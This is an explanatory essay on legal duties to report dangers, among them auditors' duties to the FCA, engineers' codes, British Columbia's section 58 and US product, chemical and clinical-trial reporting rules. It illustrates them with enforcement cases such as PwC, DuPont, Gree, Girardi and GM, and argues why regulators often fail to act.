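Under regulations made in 2001, a British auditor of a financial firm must tell the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates such firms, on forming a reasonable belief that the firm may have broken a relevant requirement and that the breach may matter to the FCA's decisions. This duty remains even if management fixes the problem. The auditor does not have to be certain or investigate first. If the belief casts doubt on the honesty of the people running the firm, auditing standards require the auditor to report as soon as practicable and without warning them. An auditor who reports in good faith does not breach any duty of confidentiality.

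This trigger depends on judgement and has a low threshold, and in August 2024 the FCA fined the audit firm PwC £15 million for ignoring it. PwC had audited London Capital & Finance (LCF), which sold high-risk "minibonds" to ordinary savers and said it lent the money to companies. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives an unusually detailed account of what the auditors knew.

PwC had expected a simple audit of about two weeks. On 8 September 2016, the day of its formal appointment, its team discovered that two of LCF's supposedly separate borrowers had paid it from the same bank account. One auditor wrote in an internal email of "something funny going on". LCF had not provided basic documents such as bank statements and signed loan agreements, and one of its senior people was aggressive towards the auditors. By 13 September the auditors were asking PwC's lawyers whether a routine email requesting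 documents might tip LCF off. At a meeting the next day, LCF denied knowing about certain directorships until the auditors produced evidence from public sources. On 20 September the team sent PwC's money-laundering unit a formal internal report of suspicious activity.

PwC never told the FCA. The audit took six weeks instead of two, and on 10 October PwC gave LCF a clean opinion. The FCA did not decide whether PwC had by then stopped suspecting fraud, because once the auditors had formed a reasonable belief, they had a duty to report, even if later evidence reassured them.

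LCF collapsed in January 2019, after selling minibonds with a face value of about £237 million to 11,625 people. Nearly three quarters of the sales, by value, came after April 2017. A report in September 2016 could have reached the FCA well before those later sales, but it would have helped the buyers only if the FCA had acted on it. The FCA did not hold PwC directly responsible for the losses.

PwC's conduct would look much better under NOCLAR. The team pressed the client for evidence, consulted specialists and lawyers, escalated its worries, and kept working until it thought it had enough evidence to sign. A disciplinary body would struggle to show from such a file that the auditors had failed to think about their responsibilities. Under the British duty, the consultation counted against PwC because it proved what the auditors had believed and when.

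That is also a weakness in the duty. PwC's staff wrote down their suspicions because the firm's procedures required it. A team that did not record its doubts would have done a worse job, but it would have left the FCA much less evidence and might have escaped a fine.

The FCA classed the breach as negligent, not deliberate or reckless, and could not identify any profit PwC had made from it. The fine was still about three times as large as the one PwC received from the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, for the quality of the audit. That fine was £7 million, reduced to £4.9 million after a discount.

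PwC's fine was the first that the FCA had imposed on an audit firm, 23 years after the regulations were made and nearly eight years after PwC failed to report its suspicions. According to Linklaters' *FCA fines auditor for failing to flag fraud suspicions*, the FCA had publicly censured an auditor for the first time only the day before. Financial Planning Today's *FCA fines PwC £15m for failures on LCF mini bonds* says that auditor, MHA MacIntyre Hudson, was censured for failing to notify the FCA that firms it audited had broken rules. Two cases in one week might mark a change of policy, but they are few for a duty that covers every auditor of an authorised firm. In PwC's case, thousands of people had already lost money, and the Serious Fraud Office had opened a criminal investigation. If the suspicion had come to nothing, the FCA would have had no reason to ask for the emails.

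### Engineers and the "appropriate" authority

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) publishes the best-known American code for engineers. Under it, if an employer or client overrules an engineer's judgement in a way that endangers life or property, the engineer must notify them and "such other authority as may be appropriate". Many state licensing boards have similar wording in their rules.

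The instruction is compulsory, but the engineer must decide which authority, if any, is appropriate. An engineer who tells their boss and concludes that no outside authority needs to know has arguably complied. The clause also applies only once someone has overruled the engineer, so it may never apply to an engineer who doesn't object. The code separately requires engineers to put public safety first, but that principle doesn't specify whom to notify or by when.

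The NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, which gives opinions on anonymized cases, has read these duties strictly. In its Case 89-7 (1989), an engineer was hired only to inspect the structure of an occupied apartment building, and the client told him that it had electrical and mechanical faults. He warned the client and mentioned the conversation briefly in his report, but did not tell any authority. The board concluded that failing to tell the authorities was unethical, even though he had promised confidentiality.

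However, the board's opinions carry no penalty, and the NSPE is a voluntary society that can do little more than expel a member. Only the states can suspend or revoke a licence. Most states exempt many engineers who work for manufacturers from needing one, so in much of the United States the heater's design engineer could ignore the code without putting a licence at risk. If the engineer did have a licence, the state licensing board would have to establish which authority was appropriate and then show that the engineer should have known this.

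### British Columbia's section 58

British Columbia's statute grew out of Mark Haddock's June 2018 review of "professional reliance", the province's practice of relying on professionals in industries such as forestry to see that companies protect the environment. Haddock made several recommendations for a statutory duty to report. Section 58 of the Professional Governance Act came into force in February 2021 and now covers six professional regulators, including those for engineers, foresters, biologists and architects.

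OSPG's *Duty to Report and Reprisal Protection* (2022), from the provincial office that oversees the six regulators, lists four barriers that had kept professionals from reporting: reluctance to report peers, fear of reprisals, a lack of clear penalties for silence, and doubt that a regulator would act on a report.

The Act deals with the last three directly. Failing to report is an offence and a ground for discipline. According to OSPG's *Annual Report 2021-2022* (2022), a regulator can fine a professional up to C$100,000, far more than it could under the laws that the Act replaced. The regulator has to handle every report as a complaint. Section 103 makes it an offence for anyone to dismiss, intimidate, penalise or otherwise discriminate against a professional for reporting. The Act addresses the reluctance to report colleagues only by compelling professionals to report, although one member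 of a team can report for all of them by naming the others.

Section 58 also applies when another law forbids disclosing the information, and it covers employers. Under the text in OSPG's *Duty to Report*, a company that dismisses a registered professional because it believes the person's work may pose a risk of significant harm must report that in writing, even if the professional resigned first. This may be the easiest part of section 58 to enforce, because a dismissal is easier to verify than a belief, though a company can always give another reason for the dismissal.

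The duty is narrow because it concerns only dangerous professionals. In a training scenario from OSPG's *Duty to Report* (2023), a consultant certifies that a project is ready despite construction faults, trusting the owner to correct them before opening. The replacement parts turn out to be faulty, and the owner opens anyway. Several other professionals on the project know all this. Section 58 would seem to require them to report the consultant's certificate, but not the owner, who is not a registered professional and is now the one putting people at risk.

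The older ethical duty, which the Act requires each profession to keep in its code, fills some of that gap. It covers the practices of "other" people, including firms and employers, and allows reports to any appropriate authority. The heater's design engineer might have no duty under section 58 if no colleague was at fault, but could still breach the code by not reporting the company. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Complaints & Discipline* treats a breach of either duty as possible grounds for discipline.

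OSPG has not made it very risky for professionals who are in doubt to stay silent. Its 2023 training guide sets out four questions, on the harm, the person responsible, whether that person was doing regulated work, and the grounds for the belief. A professional who is unsure of the answers can ask the regulator, but the guide says that in such a case the duty "may not have been triggered", a reassurance that PwC's auditors did not have.

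OSPG also prefers guidance, education and warning letters to sanctions. It expects failures to report to come to light mainly while a regulator is investigating somebody else, so a professional's silence usually stays hidden until someone complains about the person they should have reported. Illinois caught Himmel this way. The engineers' regulator can find some problems without waiting for a complaint. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *2022/2023 Annual Report* describes investigations that its staff opened after seeing media stories, and audits of 312 firms in one year, but the audits mainly test whether a firm's written procedures meet the rules.

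The protection against reprisals has had at least one small success. In August 2021 a regulator found that a lawyer's demand letter, sent on behalf of one registered professional to another, contained language that might amount to a reprisal. The lawyer agreed to withdraw it after learning of section 103. OSPG then raised the issue with the body that regulates the province's lawyers, because lawyers write so many demand letters.

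It is much harder to say how many professionals have reported under section 58. In 2022 OSPG told the regulators to keep annual figures on reports under the section, their outcomes, and charges for breaching it. The complaints tables in OSPG's annual reports do not list these separately.

The tables do give an upper limit on the number of reports, because Engineers and Geoscientists BC treats every such report as a complaint. It received 106 complaints of all kinds in the year covered by OSPG's *Annual Report 2023-2024* (2024), and 99 in the year covered by OSPG's *Professional Governance Act Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025). With about 43,000 people on its register, that is a little over two complaints a year per thousand registrants, from clients, neighbours, colleagues and others. In Illinois, reports from lawyers alone come to about four per thousand lawyers.

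The comparison is rough, because lawyers handle other people's money and theft is easier to recognise than a bad design. But it suggests that section 58 has not produced anything like the surge that followed Himmel's suspension. It is unclear whether the section has produced any increase, because OSPG had no complaint figures to publish for the Act's first year. The engineers' regulator issued 15 citations (formal disciplinary charges) in the latest year, but the table does not show whether any were for keeping quiet.

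## Manufacturers: a duty to report what they judge to be dangerous

A professional in British Columbia who isn't sure whether a colleague's work is dangerous enough to report may not have to report it, but the CPSC advises American companies to report their own products if in doubt. The companies' duty comes from section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, the rule applied to the heater company. Chemical companies have a similar duty under section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces. Both duties depend on judgement, and companies have paid millions of dollars over alleged breaches of them. In one case a judge sent two executives to prison.

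### What the information supports

Section 8(e), like section 15(b), applies when a company's information "reasonably supports the conclusion" that there is a danger. Under section 8(e), the danger is that a chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment.

As in the heater example, a regulator doesn't have to prove what anybody at the company thought. If the engineers were not worried, that is only some evidence of what a reasonable person would conclude.

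The CPSC expects a manufacturer to report if a reasonable person *could* conclude that its product creates an unreasonable risk. The SEC's up-the-ladder rule sets a higher threshold, requiring a lawyer to act only if it would be unreasonable not to see a likely violation. When reasonable people could disagree about the evidence, the manufacturer must therefore report, but the lawyer need not act.

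| | Section 15(b): consumer products | Section 8(e): chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers | Manufacturers, importers, processors and distributors, and sometimes their staff personally |
| What counts as knowing | Whatever has reached an employee able to see its significance, plus what reasonable care would have uncovered | Much the same, plus what a prudent person in that position would know |
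| Deadline | 24 hours, after up to 10 working days of investigation if the matter is unclear | 30 calendar days, or an immediate telephone call for an emergency release |
| Maximum civil penalty | $120,000 per violation, up to $17.15 million for a related series | Nearly $50,000 per violation for each day |

Each unit sold can count as a separate violation of section 15(b), so a company's potential fine reaches the cap after about 143 heaters, and further delay in reporting doesn't raise it. Under section 8(e), the potential fine grows every day until the company reports.

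Under EPA's policy statement in the Federal Register (2003), section 8(e) also requires individual officers and employees to report information if they can appreciate its significance. A company can relieve most of them of this duty by setting up an internal reporting procedure, telling staff about it, and informing each person who uses it, in writing, whether the company reported the matter to EPA. If the company did not, it must remind the employee of the right to go to EPA directly. The officials in charge of reporting remain personally liable even if the company has such a procedure. An independent laboratory that only tests the chemical has no duty under section 8(e), though it may be the first to see the result.

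Both agencies give companies guidance on what "reasonably supports" means. The CPSC lists the kinds of information that a firm should evaluate, including quality-control data, safety-related design changes, injury claims, consumer complaints, independent laboratory tests and requests from shops to return a product. Information from abroad counts if it bears on products sold in the United States. A court's finding that the product seriously injured somebody does not automatically require a report, but the Commission gives it considerable weight. The CPSC also gives examples of defects, such as a garage fan that is supposed to switch on when carbon monoxide builds up but doesn't, even if nobody knows why.

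EPA's guidance is even more specific. It treats any pattern of evidence that a chemical can cause cancer or birth defects as reportable without considering exposure further, because the chemical's presence in commerce is exposure enough. For acute poisoning, EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*, a page of questions and answers, gives thresholds based on the swallowed dose that kills half the test animals. A company should report the chemical if that dose is under 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Between 50 and 500 milligrams it should consider how many people are exposed, and above 500 it need not report. The decision "should not hinge in any way" on whether the company thinks the animal results matter for humans.

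The agencies differ on whether a product's usefulness can excuse a manufacturer from reporting. The CPSC considers usefulness, as in its example of the knife. EPA excludes economic and social benefits from the question of whether a risk is substantial, presumably because it wants to weigh them itself.

All this narrows a company's discretion but doesn't remove it. EPA's guidance is not binding, so a company can still argue that the statute didn't require a particular report. A company also doesn't have to report information that only corroborates a well-established effect, which leaves room for dispute about whether a result shows anything new.

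### DuPont's twenty years

DuPont used PFOA, a synthetic chemical that persists in human blood, to make Teflon products at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order* (Nakayama, 2005), a memo by EPA's head of enforcement with the agency's complaint attached, describes what the company's files contained.

In March 1981 3M, which supplied DuPont with PFOA, warned it of apparent eye damage in the offspring of rats exposed to the chemical. Later studies could not reproduce the damage. By that summer DuPont had blood results from eight pregnant employees. One had 0.078 parts per million of PFOA in her blood, and the blood from her baby's umbilical cord contained 0.055. The baby was normal, but the chemical had evidently crossed the placenta. In March 1982 DuPont sent EPA data showing that PFOA crossed the placenta in rats, but did not mention the women.

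DuPont was also testing local tap water. In May 1988 a sample from an employee's home contained 2.2 parts per billion of the chemical. In June 1991 the company set its own safety guideline for drinking water at 1 part per billion, and a home sample that August contained 3.9. EPA did not learn of these results at the time. In a January 2000 letter to General Electric's plastics business, a DuPont lawyer wrote that the company had reviewed whether to report the chemical's presence in the environment and had "determined" that it was not reportable. The letter gave four reasons, which EPA later called misleading.

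If DuPont had only had a duty to decide whether to report, that letter would have been a decent defence, because it recorded that the company had considered the question and answered it. EPA instead cited the letter in its complaint as evidence against DuPont.

EPA learned all of this through a lawsuit by residents near the plant. DuPont had to hand over documents in the autumn of 2000, and the residents' lawyer, Robert Bilott, sent copies to EPA on 6 March 2001. By EPA's count, DuPont had by then failed to report the information about the pregnant women for almost twenty years, since 15 June 1981. Even when EPA asked DuPont in 1997 for the known toxicological information on PFOA, DuPont left out the human data.

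The agency filed its first complaint in July 2004. Nakayama put the theoretical maximum penalty for the pregnancy data alone at $183.8 million, but explained why EPA would probably never collect it. DuPont was ready to argue that the 1981 results merely confirmed the rat studies and had not disrupted EPA's work. If a judge agreed, EPA's penalty policy would divide the sum by thirty, leaving $6.1 million. DuPont could also argue that penalties reached back only five years from the complaint, and that argument alone would leave $16.6 million. If it won both arguments, the maximum would be less than $600,000. No judge had ever awarded EPA the full daily maximum under section 8(e). The tap-water charge was even riskier for EPA, because its amnesty for late reports in the 1990s had made companies' reporting duties less clear.

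In December 2005 DuPont settled all eight charges, seven of them under section 8(e), by agreeing to pay $10.25 million and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. It admitted no liability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*. Because the case settled, no court ruled on whether the information "reasonably supported" a conclusion of substantial risk.

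The penalty was still more than ten times EPA's previous largest under section 8(e). Nakayama reported a "significant increase" after the first complaint in section 8(e) reports and in other useful information that companies volunteered. He gave no figures and was defending a settlement far below the maximum, but a rise is plausible because other chemical companies could now see that old test results might come out in a lawsuit.

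One of the smaller charges shows how EPA enforced the duty once it was paying attention. In September 2004 Bilott sent the agency blood tests showing raised PFOA levels in twelve local residents, which DuPont had not submitted. EPA charged DuPont with failing to report the results for ten days and valued the violation at $42,250.

### A treadmill and a dehumidifier

The CPSC's case against Peloton, the exercise-equipment company, rested on the number of complaints the company had received before it reported the problem. By the Commission's account, customers began reporting in December 2018 that people, pets and objects were being pulled under the back of the Tread+ treadmill. Peloton reported this on 4 March 2021, about 27 months later, when it had more than 150 such reports, including one of a child's death and 13 of injuries. In January 2023 it agreed to pay $19.065 million, about $16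 million for the late report and the rest for distributing treadmills after the recall.

The dated complaints were enough to bring the charge. But the $16 million penalty was small for a company with billions of dollars in annual sales, and the law allowed little more.

Gree USA's case began the same way and ended in criminal court. The company sold dehumidifiers made by its Chinese parent group. According to CBS News' *LA County executives sentenced for faulty dehumidifiers*, federal prosecutors said the company's executives received several reports in September 2012 that the machines were defective and could catch fire, but kept selling them for at least six months before telling the CPSC. Recall notices covering a larger group of Gree's dehumidifiers eventually listed more than 450 fires.

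Gree's companies paid a civil penalty of $15.45 million in 2016. On 28 March 2019, prosecutors charged two part owners of Gree USA, chief executive Charley Loh and chief administrative officer Simon Chu, according to Retail Consumer Products Law's *Corporate Executives Are Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report* (2025). Gree USA pleaded guilty and was fined $500,000 as part of a $91 million resolution with three Gree companies, according to the Department of Justice's *Gree Subsidiary Sentenced for Failure to Report Dangerous Dehumidifiers*.

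In November 2023 a jury convicted both men of failing to report and of conspiring to defraud the Commission. They were the first executives prosecuted for failing to report under the 1972 Act. In June 2025 a judge sentenced Loh to 40 months in prison and a $12,000 fine, and Chu to 38 months and a $5,000 fine. Both men appealed, according to Cooley's *First-Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025).

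Gree's silence was by far the shortest of the three but had the harshest consequences, probably because it involved dishonesty. Feldman (2023), in *Statement of Commissioner Peter A Feldman on Guilty Verdicts Against Gree Executives*, said that Loh and Chu deliberately withheld information and sold the machines with false safety-certification marks. A criminal conviction under the Act requires a knowing and wilful violation, so prosecutors had to prove the two men's state of mind. A regulator can rely on the "reasonably supports" test instead only in a civil case.

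Inspectors did not uncover any of the three failures to report on time. A lawyer suing DuPont exposed one, and the other two came to light when the companies reported late. A late report is unusually good evidence of delay, because the CPSC's rules for a full report call for a chronological account that starts with the first relevant information the company received. Section 15(b) therefore works better against companies that report late than against those that never report, which gives a company that is already very late an obvious reason to keep quiet.

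### Six hundred thousand late reports

A medical device manufacturer must normally report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one if it happened again. The manufacturer must still judge whether the device may have been responsible. Most of these reports record both the date the manufacturer learned of the event and the date the FDA received the report, so lateness can be measured across the whole industry.

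In a study published in the BMJ in 2025, Alexander Everhart and colleagues compared those dates for about 4.4 million manufacturers' reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. About 71% arrived on time, 4.5% were between one and six months old, and 9.1% were more than six months old. The remaining 15% or so had missing or invalid dates. Of the reports with valid dates, roughly one in six was late, or about 600,000. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports.

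The study could not count events that manufacturers never reported, and it relied on dates the manufacturers supplied. Some of the oldest reports may come from companies that went back through their complaint files and corrected earlier mistakes. Even so, a sixth is a lot for a duty with such a clear deadline.

The FDA usually responds to reporting failures by noting them at an inspection or sending a warning letter, which demands a correction but imposes no penalty. Congress allows the agency to seek a civil penalty for a reporting failure only if it was a significant or knowing departure from the rules or endangered public health. Prosecutors occasionally bring charges in extreme cases. In December 2018 a Japanese subsidiary of Olympus pleaded guilty over its failure to report infections linked to its duodenoscopes, flexible instruments that doctors pass into the gut, and agreed to pay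 $85 million. But a few such cases can have little effect on hundreds of thousands of late reports. The FDA has left most late reporting unpunished, even though the fixed deadline makes it easy to detect.

### A smaller Commission

The CPSC's enforcement looked vigorous at the start of 2025. In January, Fitbit agreed to pay $12.25 million over a smartwatch whose battery could overheat and burn the wearer. Complaints about the watch went back to 2018. The Gree sentences followed in June.

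In May President Trump dismissed three of the Commission's five members, and in July the Supreme Court let the dismissals take effect while the litigation continued. Another member left in August, leaving Peter Feldman, who had welcomed the Gree verdicts, as the only commissioner. The Justice Department also broke up its Consumer Protection Branch, which had helped prosecute Loh and Chu.

The Fitbit penalty and the Gree sentences are weak evidence of how the smaller Commission treats failures to report, because both cases began years before it shrank. Peloton's penalty came 22 months after it reported, and Fitbit's came almost three years after its recall. On that timetable, most penalties for failures discovered in late 2025 would not come before late 2027. Companies deciding whether to report may react to the Commission's smaller size sooner, since they can already see how few people are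 left to pursue them.

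## When the regulator does nothing

Professionals and companies deciding whether to report a danger can look at what regulators did in earlier cases, which was often nothing. Regulators may take no action against people who kept quiet, as the SEC had taken none under its up-the-ladder rule by 2022, or they may receive a report and not act on it.

Professionals have less reason to report when regulators don't punish silence, but ignoring reports probably does more damage, because it makes reporting pointless as well as risky. Someone who reports a client or an employer may immediately lose the client or the job, in return for only a chance that the regulator will act. British Columbia's oversight office identified doubt that the regulator would act as one of four barriers to reporting. Under the accountants' duty to decide, a regulator's record of ignoring reports is even a defensible reason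 for an auditor not to report. The regulator then receives fewer reports and may conclude that there are fewer dangers.

### One case every ten years

Outsiders usually see only the enforcement cases, and a lack of cases is very hard to interpret. The number to expect depends on four things:

Expected cases per year = reportable events × share not reported × chance of discovery × chance of pursuit

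Take two imaginary professions, each with 1,000 reportable events a year.

| | Nearly everyone reports | Half stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable events | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share not reported | 2% | 50% |
| Unreported events | 20 | 500 |
| Chance of discovery | 5% | 5% |
| Failures discovered | 1 | 25 |
| Chance of pursuit | 10% | 0.4% |
| Expected cases per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Each profession would average one case every ten years. If cases arrive at random at this rate, the chance of seeing none is 37% over ten years and 17% over eighteen. An empty record as long as the SEC's could therefore come from either profession.

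The formula simplifies by giving every failure to report the same chance of discovery. In practice, regulators mostly discover these failures after someone has been harmed, as happened with DuPont and PwC. A duty may therefore look enforced after disasters, while nobody enforces it when an unreported danger happens to cause no harm.

Each year the regulator takes no action on about one known failure in the first profession and 25 in the second. Outsiders can investigate this difference in several ways. An audit of a random sample of firms estimates the unreported share directly, if the firms kept honest records. Lawsuits uncover documents that nobody would volunteer, but only from companies that are sued. Anonymous surveys can ask professionals whether they have ever kept quiet, although some won't admit it and others won't have recognised the danger.

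A public register is the best source where one exists. If it lists everyone who owes a report and what they filed, anyone can spot a missing report, and the main unknown is what the regulator does about it.

### Tom Girardi's 205 complaints

The silence of Tom Girardi's colleagues prompted California's duty to report other lawyers. Girardi was one of the state's most prominent lawyers for injured people. The State Bar of California's *Open Letter Regarding the State Bar's Thomas V. Girardi Disclosure* (2022) counts 205 disciplinary matters about him since 1982, about 120 of which involved alleged violations over the accounts in which he held clients' money. The Bar opened 136 of the 205 before 18 December 2020, the date of a bankruptcy petition against his firm, but had never publicly disciplined him by then. The state's Supreme Court disbarred him in 2022, and a federal jury convicted him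 of wire fraud in 2024.

Three of the 205 matters led to the disbarment, which made another 64 moot, and 13 ended in private measures such as warning letters. The Bar closed the other 125, including 60 that it never investigated. On a single day in August 1992 it resolved six complaints privately, so clients who hired him the next week had no way of knowing about them. Two of the six alleged that he had misappropriated money.

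In 2021 the Bar paid a lawyer, Alyse Lazar, about $25,000 to read the old files. Fifteen were missing. In the 115 she read, she found no sign that Girardi had improperly influenced anyone, but she found that the Bar had closed some complaints without a full investigation or despite facts warranting discipline. The Bar then hired a law firm for about $1.2 million, according to the State Bar of California's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023). The firm's lawyers interviewed 74 people and obtained records from Girardi's bankrupt practice.

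Halpern May Ybarra Gelberg LLP's *Independent Investigation for the State Bar of California* (2023) describes how complaints about stolen settlements tended to end. A client who had asked repeatedly for her money would finally complain to the Bar. Girardi would then pay her, she would drop the complaint, and the Bar would close the case, often despite clear evidence of a violation. Complaints from lawyers who had worked with him and wanted their share of the fees ended the same way.

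The investigators also found that people with conflicts of interest had closed eight of the cases. While Thomas Layton was an investigator at the Bar, Girardi's firm paid more than $600,000 to him, his wife and a business they ran. Layton doesn't seem to have decided any Girardi case. But when one person threatened to report Girardi, Girardi invited them to a dinner that Layton also attended, and the guest took this as an attempt at intimidation. Another witness thought there was nowhere inside the Bar to take a concern about Girardi.

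But eight tainted cases can't explain well over a hundred closures. The California State Auditor's report *The State Bar of California's Attorney Discipline Process* (2022) found similar failures with lawyers who had no reported influence at the Bar. One lawyer received 165 complaints in seven years without any discipline. The Bar closed 87 complaints about another over 20 years and sought disbarment only after a federal conviction for money laundering. The Bar commonly dropped a case when the client withdrew the complaint, which benefited lawyers who could afford to pay off complainants.

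Almost none of this was public until the Los Angeles Times sued and the Bar agreed to release the records. Before that, Girardi's clean disciplinary record did not distinguish him from an honest lawyer.

An earlier duty to report colleagues therefore probably would not have stopped him. A lawyer's report might have come with better documents than a client's, and a colleague with no claim to the money would have been harder to buy off. But the report would have gone to the same office, which already had 136 matters about him.

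### Trial results that anyone can check

American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post a summary of their results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of finishing. Congress created the duty in 2007, and detailed rules took effect in January 2017. The FDA can seek fines of up to $10,000 a day. The duty has something close to a fixed-event trigger, and both the date and the absence of results are publicly visible, so the chance of discovery should be nearly 100%.

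Early compliance was poor. Balfour (2020) reported that 41% of trials had posted results on time, and that trials sponsored by the US government had the worst record. Strict enforcement could have raised more than $4 billion in fines. By October 2023, compliance was 77.7% (15,095 of 19,429 trials), according to an independent tracker cited by the newsletter *Worst Pills, Best Pills*. In April 2026 the FDA (2026) announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the duty had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. These figures measure different things, so they don't show whether compliance has recently improved or worsened, but thousands of trials clearly lack results.

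The FDA has fined nobody. It first sends a private warning, called a pre-notice, and had sent 232 of these since 2013, Columbia Gorge News reported in April 2026. The next step is a formal notice of noncompliance. In July 2026, the agency's public table, FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov*, listed eight of these notices, and its column for fines was empty. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reported two more letters, sent in October to Duchesnay and Addex.

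In terms of the formula, enforcement here is weak almost entirely because the chance of pursuit is low. The tracker counted 4,334 noncompliant trials in October 2023, and by that December the FDA had issued five notices, about one for every 870 trials.

The FDA (2024), however, wrote that more than 430 inspections since 2017 had found few breaches. The inspectors may well have been right about the sponsors they visited, but those sponsors were not a random sample, so the findings can't be assumed to hold for others. Tidmarsh, who ran the agency's drug centre at the time, noted in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity* that large companies generally report better than academic medical centres. Without the public register, the inspections would have been the best evidence available.

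The duty has probably done some good even without fines. Among trials affiliated with seven California universities, 46% had posted summary results on the site, against 77% of trials under a legal mandate, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. Trials under a mandate differ in other ways, such as who runs them, so the law may not explain the whole gap. But sponsors seem to respond, up to a point, to a clear rule and a public list. Enforcement would be needed to get results posted for the remaining quarter or so.

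### What the road safety agency knew

In some General Motors cars of the 2000s, including the Chevrolet Cobalt and Saturn Ion, the ignition switch turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. That cut the engine and power steering and disabled the airbags.

American carmakers must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration within five working days of deciding that a safety defect exists. General Motors (GM) engineers knew about a loose ignition switch for years before the company recalled the cars in February 2014. In 2006, GM fitted a stronger switch without changing the part number, which made the fault harder to trace. The fund it later set up for victims accepted claims for 124 deaths.

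In 2014 GM paid a $35 million civil penalty, the legal maximum at the time, for failing to report the defect. In 2015 it paid $900 million to settle a criminal case in which it admitted hiding the defect from NHTSA. But NHTSA was also receiving regular data on deaths, injuries and faults from GM, as the law requires, and complaints from drivers.

In September 2007 the head of the NHTSA division that looks for new defects recommended an investigation into airbags failing to open in these cars. He cited 29 complaints, four fatal crashes and 14 reports from GM's own field staff. NHTSA also had a study of an October 2006 crash in Wisconsin that killed two teenagers. A state trooper had concluded that the ignition was in the accessory position and that this had kept the airbags from opening. Investigators from Indiana University, working for NHTSA, raised the same possibility in April 2007.

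That November a panel of NHTSA officials decided not to open an investigation because the rate of complaints did not stand out from the rate for similar cars. The agency looked again in 2010 and saw no trend.

Comparing rates is a reasonable way to sort through tens of thousands of complaints a year, but it doesn't work well when the important clue is an explanation in a single file. House investigators concluded in 2014 that NHTSA staff had not understood how the airbags depended on the ignition. In its own 2015 review, the agency accepted that it should have considered other theories and pressed GM harder.

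A lawsuit eventually exposed the change of switch. Brooke Melton died in Georgia in 2010 when her Cobalt lost power and crashed. An engineer working for her parents' lawyer took apart old and new switches and found that they differed despite having the same part number, a comparison NHTSA could have made in 2007.

An investigation at that point might still have failed, since GM was not being candid. But it would have required GM to answer formal questions about the airbags seven years before the recall.

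### Why outsiders can rarely force action

People who think a federal agency is ignoring a danger can ask it to act, but courts will seldom force it to. The leading case, *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), also involved the FDA. Prisoners on death row asked the agency to stop states from using drugs for lethal injections, a use it had never approved. The FDA refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce.

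The Court reasoned that an agency has to weigh whether a violation occurred, whether it would win, whether the case fits its policies and whether the money would do more good elsewhere, and that judges are badly placed to second-guess those judgments. It added that an agency that does nothing isn't coercing anyone, and it compared a decision not to enforce to a prosecutor's choice not to bring charges.

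There are exceptions:

- Congress can limit the discretion by telling an agency when it must act. In *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975) the Supreme Court allowed review because the statute required the labour secretary to sue over a rigged union election once he found probable cause.
- The Court left open the possibility of review when an agency refuses only because it wrongly believes it has no jurisdiction.
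- It also left open review of a general policy so extreme that the agency has abdicated its responsibilities. Courts have rarely found one.

An agency's refusal to write a rule is easier to challenge in court than its refusal to enforce the law. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), states and environmental groups successfully challenged the EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases. Some laws, mostly environmental ones, also let citizens sue violators directly.

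The exceptions have been of limited use in road safety and clinical trials. In *Center for Auto Safety v. Dole* (1988), a federal appeals court applied *Heckler* to NHTSA and refused to review its decision not to reopen an investigation into Ford transmissions. Anyone who sued over the 2007 decision on the Cobalt would have faced that precedent, and potential plaintiffs may not have known about the 2007 decision.

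The clinical trials law requires the FDA to issue a notice of noncompliance once it determines that a sponsor has broken the rules. But the FDA decides when it has made that determination, so its duty to act depends on its own judgement, much like a manufacturer's duty to report.

In February 2023 the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 pre-notices a year and to fine sponsors who ignored formal notices. A year later the FDA refused both requests, quoting *Heckler*'s statement that enforcement is "generally committed to an agency's absolute discretion", but agreed to publish its pre-notices. Outsiders have had more success challenging the government's interpretation of the rules. In *Seife v. HHS* (2020) a federal judge held that the government had wrongly excused some older trials from posting their results. The ruling extended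 the duty to more trials but couldn't make the FDA enforce it.

*Heckler* doesn't govern the State Bar of California, which is a state body. People unhappy with the Bar's decisions once had a grievance panel that could reopen a complaint. The panel reopened two complaints against Girardi, in 1990 and 1991. The Bar resolved one privately and closed the other again for insufficient evidence.

### Budget, proof and priorities

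Regulators give reasons for inaction, as the FDA did in its answer to the petition. It said it has limited staff and assigns them where they will do the most for public health. To fine a sponsor, it must gather documents and witnesses, prove the violation on the balance of probabilities at a hearing before an administrative judge, and perhaps defend two appeals. It also has no software that can reliably identify which trials the law covers, so staff have to check confidential documents by hand.

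Regulators are short of staff, and the shortage was worst at NHTSA. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that one employee did the first screening of every consumer complaint, about 330 a day. The State Bar also told the auditor that it would need significant additional resources to improve. But its prosecutors and disciplinary court had a budget of nearly $75 million in 2021, and it had already paid for investigations of Girardi that produced no results. One of its more basic problems was that its computer system sorted allegations into 672 types with no broader categories, so staff had trouble seeing when a new complaint against a lawyer resembled earlier ones.

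Cost explains the FDA's lack of fines better than its lack of letters, which are cheap and work quickly. In a study of FDA records reported by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the median time for sponsors to supply missing information after 57 pre-notices was 22 days. Yet the FDA sent 232 pre-notices in 13 years, or about 18 a year. At that rate, covering 3,000 trials would take more than 160 years.

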